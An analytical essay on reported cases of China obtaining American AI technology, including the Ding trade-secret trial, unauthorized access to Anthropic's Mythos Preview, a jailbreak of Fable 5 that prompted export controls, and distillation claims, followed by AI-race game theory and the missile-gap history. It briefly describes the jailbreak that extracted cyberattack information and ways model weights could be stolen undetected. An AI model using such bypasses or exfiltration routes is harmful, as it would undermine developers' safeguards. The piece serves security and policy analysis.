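Closing accounts, which is how Anthropic could shut GTG-1002 out of Claude, would not stop a thief who had copied the company's code or weights. Since 2024, American officials and journalists have reported several cases in which China, or someone linked to it, may have obtained technology that American AI companies meant to keep to themselves. The evidence ranges from a full criminal trial to a claim by one unnamed person.

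### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best evidence comes from a federal court case in San Francisco. In 2019 Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, to write software that helps the graphics chips in its AI data centres work efficiently. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) accuses him of copying confidential documents between May 2022 and May 2023 by pasting their text into the Notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal cloud account.

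Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, published after the trial, gives "more than two thousand pages". The lower number probably covers only the documents that prosecutors presented as trade secrets.

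The indictment sorts the trade secrets into seven categories, all about computing infrastructure. The files described Google's own AI chips (TPUs), the machines that hold them, and a custom network card. They also described the software that lets the chips communicate and makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. Google trains its Gemini models on such systems, but none of the categories covers any model's weights.

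Someone with these files could learn how Google gets so many chips to work together, a hard task that Chinese companies would like to do better. They would still have to obtain the chips and train a model. The files would have been more useful to a company that builds data centres than to an army that wanted a chatbot quickly.

In June 2022, a few weeks after Ding's first upload, the head of a Beijing startup called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, to develop software for coordinating AI chips. A Zhisuan document cited the team's experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding did not tell Google about either company. While he was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance so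 that he would appear to be at work.

### What the espionage charge required

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*, Associated Press). The superseding indictment of February 2025 raised this to seven counts and added seven counts of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for each category of secrets.

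The US Code's section on *Economic espionage* (2021) covers anyone who takes a trade secret "intending or knowing" that this will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent, so a person can commit the offence without working for a foreign government. An instrumentality can be a company that a foreign government substantially owns or controls.

Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges because no government had sponsored the theft and he had never managed to disclose the secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, ruling that the law requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure and that the benefit to the foreign government could be strategic or reputational, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). Under this reading, a court can convict someone of economic espionage for China even if the Chinese government did not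 know of the thief or receive any of the files.

On 29 January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. An FBI official said that he had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government", and the Washington think tank FDD used almost the same words in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026). The jury only had to conclude that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled, or knew that he would, not that he had acted on the government's behalf.

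Prosecutors had some evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese state. His presentations to investors cited Chinese policies that promote AI. He applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that his product would help China reach an international level of computing power. An internal Zhisuan memo listed government agencies and universities as possible customers. The Justice Department also said he intended to help two state-controlled organisations with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

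Prosecutors had told the jury that the theft took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that Ding was interested in state customers came from the following autumn. Ding did download the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was already courting those customers, but in June 2026 Chhabria told prosecutors that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. Because of this mismatch in dates, he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August and let the seven theft convictions stand.

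Better-organised prosecutors might have overcome this objection. But Judge Chhabria also found that the trial had not tied any of Ding's Chinese colleagues to the state, or shown that he planned to hand the secrets to an official. These findings make the acquittal relevant to China's role. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", an aim shared by many companies in China and elsewhere.

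The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* correctly says that prosecutors never proved Ding "was working for China", but they could have won without proving it.

### The sentence, the sanctions and two other cases

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes his earlier acquittal ruling, in which he described its execution as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding's lawyers said that Zhisuan was defunct.

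The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction. A higher court could restore the espionage counts or overturn the theft convictions.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the startup incubator MiraclePlus, and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

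MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. According to the indictment, Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 that gave a company affiliated with MiraclePlus 7 percent of Zhisuan in return for capital. Both could be true if MiraclePlus is distinguishing itself from the affiliate, or if the money never arrived. The US sanctioned a startup and its alleged backers, and the State Department did not accuse a Chinese ministry or military unit of receiving the files.

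Comparable AI cases are scarce. The FBI called Ding's conviction the first for AI-related economic espionage, and it lasted less than seven months. Outside AI, Chenguang Gong, a former engineer at a company in southern California, was sentenced to 46 months in prison for stealing technology that detects missile launches, according to the Justice Department. His files had obvious military value, but he pleaded guilty to ordinary trade secret theft, which does not require proof of a benefit to a foreign state. In July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

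The Ding case is therefore strong evidence that an employee can take valuable AI designs from a leading American company and offer his skills to Chinese investors, but weak evidence that the Chinese state obtained those designs.

### Strangers inside Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before hackers found them. On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private chat group on Discord also got in. The case had no known link to China at first, and it never reached a court.

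Bloomberg first reported that a group of users had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and Fortune recounted the story in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One member was an Anthropic contractor, or worked for one, and already had some access. The group guessed where the new model was from information about how Anthropic had set up its earlier models, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly used Mythos regularly, but not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published.

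Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It did not confirm the details or dismiss the report.

Fortune's story describes the group using Mythos Preview while it ran on somebody else's servers. Nothing in the story suggests that the group had the weights, although the word "leaked" in the headline could imply that the group copied the model and passed it on.

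Fortune also interviewed David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, who said that if a random Discord group had got in, "it's already been breached by China". The quotation alone reads like news of a second break-in, but Lindner was estimating what China could have done and gave no evidence that it had done it. His reasoning is partly reasonable, since thousands of employees at the 40 companies probably had access and a foreign intelligence service has more money and patience than a chat group.

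### The June restriction and its three explanations

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with guardrails meant to prevent its use for hacking. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or the underlying model, Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for everyone.

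Why the government did this depends on who is speaking.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said on X the next day that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's guardrails. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. A person close to the White House identified the partner as Amazon. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to obtain restricted information about cyberattacks, and that the company's chief executive had raised the matter with senior officials on the Thursday.

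Anthropic's account overlaps with this but is less flattering to the government. The company wrote that officials had not identified specific concerns, but that it understood they believed they knew of a jailbreak. Amodei reportedly argued on calls with officials that the method was narrow and did not defeat the safeguards as a whole. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model, while White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate.

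The third explanation is that the White House acted "partly over suspicions" that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti (2026) reported this for the news site Semafor on 13 June, in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, citing one person familiar with the matter. He wrote that it was unclear how the White House had learned of the issue, which organisation had accessed the model, and how it had got in.

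Albergotti claimed only that officials had a suspicion, which was one reason among several. "China-linked" could describe a military unit, a company, a criminal gang or a reseller with Chinese customers. "Accessed" most naturally means that the group used the model, as the Discord users had. Albergotti also warned that China could try to copy Mythos through distillation, which would be unnecessary for anyone who already had the weights. He used "Mythos" for both the April model and its June successor, so it is unclear which one the group was suspected of accessing.

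The White House and Sacks did not immediately respond to Albergotti's questions. Sacks's post did not mention China, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

This last point counts against the suspicion, though not decisively. If officials thought a China-linked group was using Mythos, the quickest way to stop it was to tell Anthropic, which could search its logs and close the accounts. They may have kept quiet to protect an intelligence source, or because they had too little to tell. Anthropic's statement also covers only conversations about one subject, so it doesn't rule out that another agency had raised Chinese access on another occasion.

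Sacks's explanation and Albergotti's can both be true, because a government already worried about China would take a jailbreak more seriously. But named officials have supported only the jailbreak explanation. The jailbreak was also the problem the administration publicly asked Anthropic to solve. Sacks said he hoped the company would fix it so that Fable could return to general release as soon as possible, and he set no condition about Chinese users.

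No public confirmation of the suspicion has appeared since. The closest to confirmation is a joint advisory in September, in which the FBI, CISA and the NSA claimed that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5. If that is right, a Chinese company obtained answers from the public version of the model. The claim does not identify Albergotti's group, and it would not mean that the Chinese state has Mythos itself.

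### How a suspicion turns into a breach

Other outlets repeated the Semafor story within hours but changed the claim. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) kept the word "suspicions" and added "if confirmed", but specified that the model was Mythos 5. The Verge's *China may have accessed Mythos* referred in its headline to China rather than a group linked to China, though it noted lower down that the White House had not confirmed the report.

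Nolan's article in Fortune changed a different detail, attributing to Semafor the claim that the group had already used the jailbreak that Amazon discovered. Albergotti's story, as updated that Saturday evening, says that nobody knew how the group got in, though an earlier version may have read differently. Fortune's wording merges the two explanations into a single account in which China had already exploited the flaw that Amazon found. It also refers to "unnamed sources", whereas Albergotti cites one person for the suspicion.

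CyberMaterial, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that the White House may have acted after "intelligence suggested" that a China-linked group had gained access. Albergotti had not mentioned intelligence. The suspicion could have come from an intercepted message, a company's tip or an official's guess. A reader of CyberMaterial's version would reasonably assume that an agency had collected and assessed evidence.

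These changes are understandable. Each writer shortened a sentence or filled a gap with a likely detail, and the more careful outlets kept some of the warnings. But qualifications are easy to cut, and the next writer often works from the shortened version.

A viral claim that Mythos had breached the NSA was also later corrected, by the journalist whose quotation had started it. Even if true, the claim would not have shown that China had the model, because it was about something the model had supposedly done. But together with the Semafor story, it could give the impression that an American cyber weapon was out of control and already in China's possession, which neither report supports.

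### Whether China has stolen a frontier model's weights

No public evidence shows that the Chinese state holds the weights of a closed American frontier model. Ding's files did not include weights, the Discord group used a running model, and Albergotti reported a suspicion of access. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic and the American agencies describe used the models' answers. To get the weights, somebody would have had to copy them from a company or one of its suppliers. No published court case, company disclosure or official finding describes this happening.

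That is reassuring only to the extent that a theft would be likely to come to light, and the Ding case suggests that one could go undetected for a long time. Google logged file transfers, restricted access to sensitive documents and used software and analysts to look for suspicious behaviour, but it did not discover his uploads of 2022 and 2023 until 29 December 2023, about 19 months after the first one. It did notice a smaller batch that he uploaded from China that December. Ding then assured an investigator that he had no plans to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google searched his full history only after learning that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference. Without that public appearance, the earlier uploads might have gone unnoticed for longer.

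Weights are larger than PDF files, so their theft should be easier to detect. Copying a 1.6-terabyte model the size of DeepSeek's V4 Pro would take about three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. A company can limit how much data leaves the servers that hold its weights, and a transfer of that size should trigger an alert. An intelligence service could try to avoid detection by copying the file slowly over several weeks, or by recruiting an employee who is allowed to move it.

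Most of those who knew of a successful theft would have reasons to keep quiet. The company that made the model might fear for its reputation and contracts. An American agency that found the weights on a Chinese server would probably not want to reveal that it could see into that server. The company might also not notice the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and the thieves could run the model on an isolated network where the company would see no prompts.

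Some indirect evidence suggests that China has not stolen American models and shared them widely. Chinese developers have apparently gone to great trouble to collect American models' answers through fake accounts, which they would hardly need to do if they had the weights. Their released models also still trail the best American ones. But this evidence does little to show whether an intelligence agency stole a model and kept it secret. Such an agency might even prefer that Chinese companies keep distilling American models, because a sudden improvement in the companies' own models would reveal the theft.

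Chinese intelligence services plausibly want these weights and might be able to steal them. No such theft is publicly documented, so any estimate of how likely they are to have succeeded has to rest on general views about Chinese hackers and American security.

### Five questions for the next report

More reports like these will probably appear, and most readers will have no way to investigate them. Five questions help readers decide how much to believe.

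1. Who is the original source? Ten articles that cite one another add nothing to the first. All the versions of the suspicion about Mythos described here lead back to Albergotti and the person he spoke to. It is worth opening the first report, since it often contains the doubts that later ones left out.

2. What kind of access does the report claim? "Obtained", "breached" and "leaked" can each mean that someone used a model, collected its answers, took documents about it or copied its weights. If the report doesn't specify, the weakest of these is usually the safest reading.

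3. What evidence has anyone shown? The Ding indictment gives upload dates, names of companies and passages from documents, and his lawyers could challenge all of it in court. A good anonymous source may know more than a prosecutor, but readers can't check what the source knows.

4. Who gains if people believe it? The White House was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the military use of its models, and critics were calling the June restriction an overreach. A suspicion about China made the restriction easier to defend. (Sacks denied that the earlier dispute had played any part.) Prosecutors have interests too. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that they would not have charged Ding over a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, but it is a good reason to ask for more evidence.

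5. Has anything confirmed or corrected it since? A reader who stopped following the Ding case in February 2026 would still believe that a court had established economic espionage for China. One who stopped in August might think the matter closed, although the government's appeal could yet bring the convictions back.

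## How uncertainty about a rival drives a race: formal models and the missile gap

Governments often have to act on a suspicion before they can confirm it. If American officials suspect that China has a secret frontier model, they must decide whether to speed up their own work. Chinese officials face the same problem with American programmes. Political scientists first studied this problem in races to build warships and missiles, and since 2013 several researchers have built mathematical models of it for AI.

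### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that much of what makes one state safer makes others less safe, even if it means them no harm. Homeowners rarely have this problem, since they can put bars on their windows without threatening anyone. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid German ports and cut Germany off from its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, the British objected that it could only be a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right about the German fleet but often overlooked the threat their own navy posed to Germany.

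The strength of the dilemma depends partly on what each side wants most. Jervis compares two games in which two states each choose whether to arm or hold back. In the Stag Hunt, both states would most like to hold back together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each would most like to arm while the other holds back. In both games, the worst outcome for a state is to hold back while the other arms.

Uncertainty about the rival matters most in the Stag Hunt, where a state arms only because it fears that the other will. Suppose a state values holding back together at 4, arming alone at 3, arming together at 2 and holding back alone at 1. It should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If holding back alone would be a catastrophe worth −5, it has to be more than 87.5 percent sure. These numbers are only an illustration, but Jervis makes the same point in words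 when he argues that vulnerable states can't risk trusting others. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, each state does better by arming, whatever it believes about the other.

People who want the United States to race for AGI often have the Prisoner's Dilemma in mind. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this view, arguing that racing is against a country's own interest because it makes catastrophe more likely and also makes the opponent more likely to race. If they are right, good evidence that China has no crash programme would be a strong reason for the United States to slow down. That evidence matters much less if the Prisoner's Dilemma is the better description.

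Jervis also describes a failure of empathy that makes the dilemma worse. A government knows that its own weapons are for defence and assumes that its rival knows this too, so when the rival arms in response, the government concludes that the rival is planning an attack. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that NATO was aimed only at aggressors, and quoted the Bible on the guilty who flee when nobody is chasing them. But empathy can also be misplaced. In the 1930s the British treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances, which Jervis says helped destroy Europe. The theory explains how two peaceful states can end up in an arms race, but a government can't use it to determine whether its rival is peaceful.

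### Why rivals don't simply tell each other the truth

If fear is the problem, two governments could in principle share information to reduce it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains why this often fails. He asks why states fight at all, since war is costly and both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand on whatever outcome the war would produce. In his view, the security dilemma alone doesn't answer this because it doesn't explain what stops the two sides from striking a bargain.

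Part of his answer is that leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. A weak state can exaggerate its strength to win concessions, while a strong one may hide a new weapon so that nobody prepares for it. Each side knows the other has these reasons, so ordinary statements are not very convincing. For example, a Chinese official would give much the same denial of a secret frontier model whether or not one existed.

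Fearon's other mechanism is that states can't always bind themselves to a deal. Two governments might both prefer to stop an AI project, but each could restart it later, and no world authority would punish the one that did. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to AI and considers the commitment problem the more dangerous. Fearon's theory is about war, so applying it to a technology race takes an extra step, but the reasons for bluffing and hiding are much the same. A race may also strengthen those reasons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that AI racing is likely to promote secrecy, which would leave each side knowing even less about the other.

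### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford, presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI first. The probability that the AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone.

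A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if the other team's AI works. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. Let L be the leader's advantage in capability, e the enmity between the teams, and s the leader's safety.

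1. To overtake, the team behind must cut its own safety to just below s − L.
2. If it does so and wins, its expected payoff is about s − L.
3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s.
4. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s − L is greater than (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s being greater than L ÷ e.
5. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the other team to overtake, so it chooses L ÷ e, or complete safety if L ÷ e is more than 1.

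With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.6, the leader can keep its safety at 0.75, and the probability of disaster is 25 percent. The team behind could win only by cutting its safety below 0.15, for an expected payoff of about 0.15, the same as if it let the leader win. With a lead of only 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.25 and the probability of disaster rises to 75 percent. A lead of 0.8 or more would let the leader take every precaution.

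### What a wrong guess costs

In this version of the model, both teams know the true lead. Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertain information only as a possible refinement, but their formula can illustrate what happens when the leader is wrong about the size of its lead. The table keeps enmity at 0.8.

| True lead | Lead the leader believes it has | Leader's safety | Winner | Probability of disaster |
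|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.75 | leader | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 | leader | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | leader | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | rival | about 45% |

(In the last row, the rival knows the true lead and foresees the leader's choice, so it wins with a safety just under 0.55.)

A leader that overestimates its rival triples the probability of disaster and gains nothing, because it would have won anyway. Its expected payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.25, and the rival's falls too. The mistake is easy to miss because the leader still wins the race and may attribute the win to its haste.

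A leader that underestimates its rival loses the race, and governments tend to fear this mistake more than overestimating. In this example, however, underestimating does less harm, even to the leader, whose expected payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.11. The probability of disaster goes down because the rival can win without cutting safety very much. Other numbers would give other results, and a government that considered defeat as bad as disaster (an enmity of 1) would lose everything by being overtaken. But the example shows that assuming the worst about a rival is not necessarily the cautious choice.

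### When more knowledge makes things worse

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their own surprise, that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They assume that chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. For two teams with an enmity of 0.8, their formulas give these average probabilities of disaster:

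| What each team knows | Maximum capability 1 | Maximum capability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| no capabilities | 37.5% | 0% |
| only its own capability | 63.0% | 27.0% |
| both capabilities | 58.7% | 34.7% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has an even chance of winning. It can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would help, and half the time it would be the one running the dangerous project. If teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones cut corners. If they know both, a leader with a rival close behind does so instead. Which kind of knowledge is more dangerous depends on how much skill matters. When skill matters a lot, knowing both capabilities is more dangerous, because close races remain fairly common while it is rare for both teams to be weak.

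This is consistent with the earlier illustration, in which a leader with better information would have been safer, because the two compare different things. In the paper's first case, the teams know that they are ignorant and act accordingly, and the result is an average over all the leads that chance might produce. In the illustration, the leader is confident of something false, and correcting its mistake reduces the danger because the true lead is large. If the true lead were small and both teams had been ignorant of it, learning this would alarm the leader and could make the race more dangerous.

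So it is hard to say in general whether publishing the capability gap between China and the United States makes the world safer. In a model like this, a finding that China is far behind should calm the leader, but a finding that the two are nearly level could do the opposite. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might share more information in some situations and less in others, but warn that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

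### Adding luck, and adding people

In the Oxford model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes the luck involved in real research. Its formula uses a number called decisiveness to describe how reliably better performance leads to victory. A state whose performance is 0.2 ahead has about a 55 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and about an 88 percent chance when it is 10.

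Highly decisive races tend to be more dangerous, because giving up a little safety greatly improves a side's chance of winning. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. In one example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because it can lead a weak state to stop competing. Knowing nothing is never riskier than having only private knowledge.

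Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much better idea of what the work required, and extra effort was more likely to produce results. They conclude that, for AI, openness helps most while progress is hard to predict, and that unfounded hype about rapid progress can make a race more dangerous.

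In other models, a large lead is safe only under some conditions. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile or not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that a larger gap increases the risk in that model when hostility is high. *The IAEA Solution* examines an arrangement in which the leading state shares other discoveries and the trailing state agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. This gives the trailing state a reason to keep its promise, which helps with Fearon's commitment problem.

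All these models assume states calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a similar situation. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, and that participants' general attitude to risk could not explain those choices on its own.

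The experiment is some evidence that fear of a rival affects people as the theory predicts, though it is a limited guide to arms races. A reckless player in the game endangered only their own winnings. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of an AI race, also confines the risk to the reckless player, but in the Oxford model the winner's recklessness can ruin everyone. Players in a laboratory also don't get conflicting advice from intelligence agencies, generals and voters.

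### The missile gap

The United States had all of these in the late 1950s, when it badly overestimated the number of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and within weeks launched the first satellites, Sputnik 1 and 2. That December, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet ICBM programme had an extremely high priority and might be a crash programme. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), the CIA's internal history, treats this estimate as the start of the controversy.

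The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". The CIA knew that he liked to boast, but its analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June. Khrushchev had the kind of incentive Fearon describes, because the Americans could not see the factories and he was trying to force the Western powers to accept his terms on Germany and Berlin.

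Some evidence suggested that the Soviet missile programme was moving more slowly than expected. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts reviewed the Soviet tests for the CIA. They had expected 20 to 30 tests since the previous November, but the Soviets had carried out only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. Even so, it thought the Soviets might deploy as many as 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

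The next major estimate, which the agencies approved in February 1960, projected the number of launchers with missiles ready to fire. Parkinson and Potter compare the projections with the numbers that analysts later established:

| Launchers in the middle of | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Joint estimate | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
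| Air Force estimate | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The lower figures assumed that one factory was making the missiles, and the higher ones assumed two. In early February 1960, the head of the CIA's missile branch stressed to the agency's director, Allen Dulles, that nobody had yet identified a Soviet ICBM launch site. This was weak evidence that there were none, because the Soviet Union was enormous and American spy planes had photographed little of it. Researchers looking for a secret Chinese training run have a similar difficulty.

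### Who believed the high figures, and who gained

The US armed services' estimates of Soviet missile strength were in line with their budget interests. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA document, the Army and Navy had estimated the previous year that the Soviets would have 50 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961. The CIA had estimated 150 and the Air Force 200. The Air Force was responsible for America's own ICBMs and bombers, so a large Soviet force was an argument for giving it more money. The Army and Navy competed with it for the defence budget.

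Politicians also had reasons to prefer the high figures. In January 1960, an election year, Senator Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat who hoped to become president, chaired a hostile hearing on the subject. A former defence secretary had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States, and Johnson wanted to know why the administration had changed its "yardstick". The new defence secretary, Thomas Gates, had explained that analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. The change was sensible, but it sounded like an excuse. John F. Kennedy later made the missile gap an issue in his successful presidential campaign.

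Self-interest only partly explains the disagreement over Soviet missiles. The Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, accepted that the Soviets had no crash programme, but argued that they wanted decisive superiority over the United States and would keep building until they had it. Photographs of launchers could not directly refute this judgement about Soviet aims. Several members of the panel that found a "deliberate" pace worked for companies that made weapons or military electronics, even though such companies might have gained from a more frightening finding. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* makes a related point about AI, that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders can interpret the same uncertainty differently, even within one government.

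### What the satellites showed

In May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and President Eisenhower ended the flights over their territory. A few months later the first Corona photographic satellites began to replace the flights, as Gresham recounts in a popular history. Several successful missions followed in the summer of 1961. The Americans also had documents about problems in the Soviet missile programme from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West. According to the history website Weapons and Warfare, his material had little effect at first because it contradicted what analysts expected and they were not yet sure they could trust him.

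An official memo of 6 September 1961, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, recorded opinions on the number of Soviet ICBM launchers ranging from "a few" to 125. Later that month, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25. The revised estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), reports the first definite identification of ICBM bases and good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to have them. The published version omits many details of how the agencies knew this. The Air Force still disagreed and put the number at about 50.

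The agencies now thought that the Soviets had decided around 1958 to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were powerful but cumbersome, and to work on a smaller model. Analysts had seen the tests continue and assumed that large-scale deployment would follow. Parkinson and Potter call this assumption the main flaw in the earlier estimate. Anyone interpreting Chinese tenders and data centres risks a similar mistake, because these may show what the state could do without showing what it has decided to do.

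In the same estimate, the agencies again counted 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, mostly within reach of Europe, so they did not find the Soviet Union weak in general. They had been about right on these missiles before, and their new ICBM forecast was also good. They expected 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

By 1961 the United States had built 40 ICBMs to the Soviets' 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this build-up to the mistaken belief that the Soviets were ahead, and suggest that a credible disclosure by Moscow might have prevented it. The belief helped to start the build-up, but the United States added most of the missiles after September 1961, when its leaders knew the Soviets were behind. By then the programmes had contractors, budgets and supporters in Congress, and the Soviets still planned a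 much larger force. Correcting a mistaken belief about a rival may therefore not stop a build-up that the belief helped to start.

Honest disclosure would also have hurt Khrushchev by revealing how weak he was. In 1962 he secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, within range of the United States. Many historians think he did so partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. If so, his bluff had helped create an American lead that made him less safe.

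The missile gap is an inexact test of the racing models. Emery-Xu and colleagues use it to illustrate private information, but in their model no side is systematically wrong about its rival. The danger in their model is an accident during the development of a new technology, whereas the missile race was mostly about building more of a weapon that both sides already had. The missile gap is better evidence for Jervis's and Fearon's arguments than for any particular formula.

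### Programmes that outsiders missed

Governments have also long underestimated each other's programmes. Before Sputnik, the Americans knew that the Soviets had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and Eisenhower gave the American one a low priority. The surprise may have made analysts readier to believe high missile figures afterwards, because they did not want to underestimate the Soviets again. South Africa assembled its first nuclear bomb in 1979 and had six by 1990. Foreign governments were suspicious but did not realise how advanced its programme was.

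The Soviet biological weapons programme was the most serious case. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its programme in secret, much of it under an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Some of the work took place in "closed cities", which most maps omitted and ordinary Soviet citizens could not enter.

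In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. (Emery-Xu and colleagues date the accident to 1982 and put the death toll at more than 100.) Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth, but Western agencies did not understand the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme until a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

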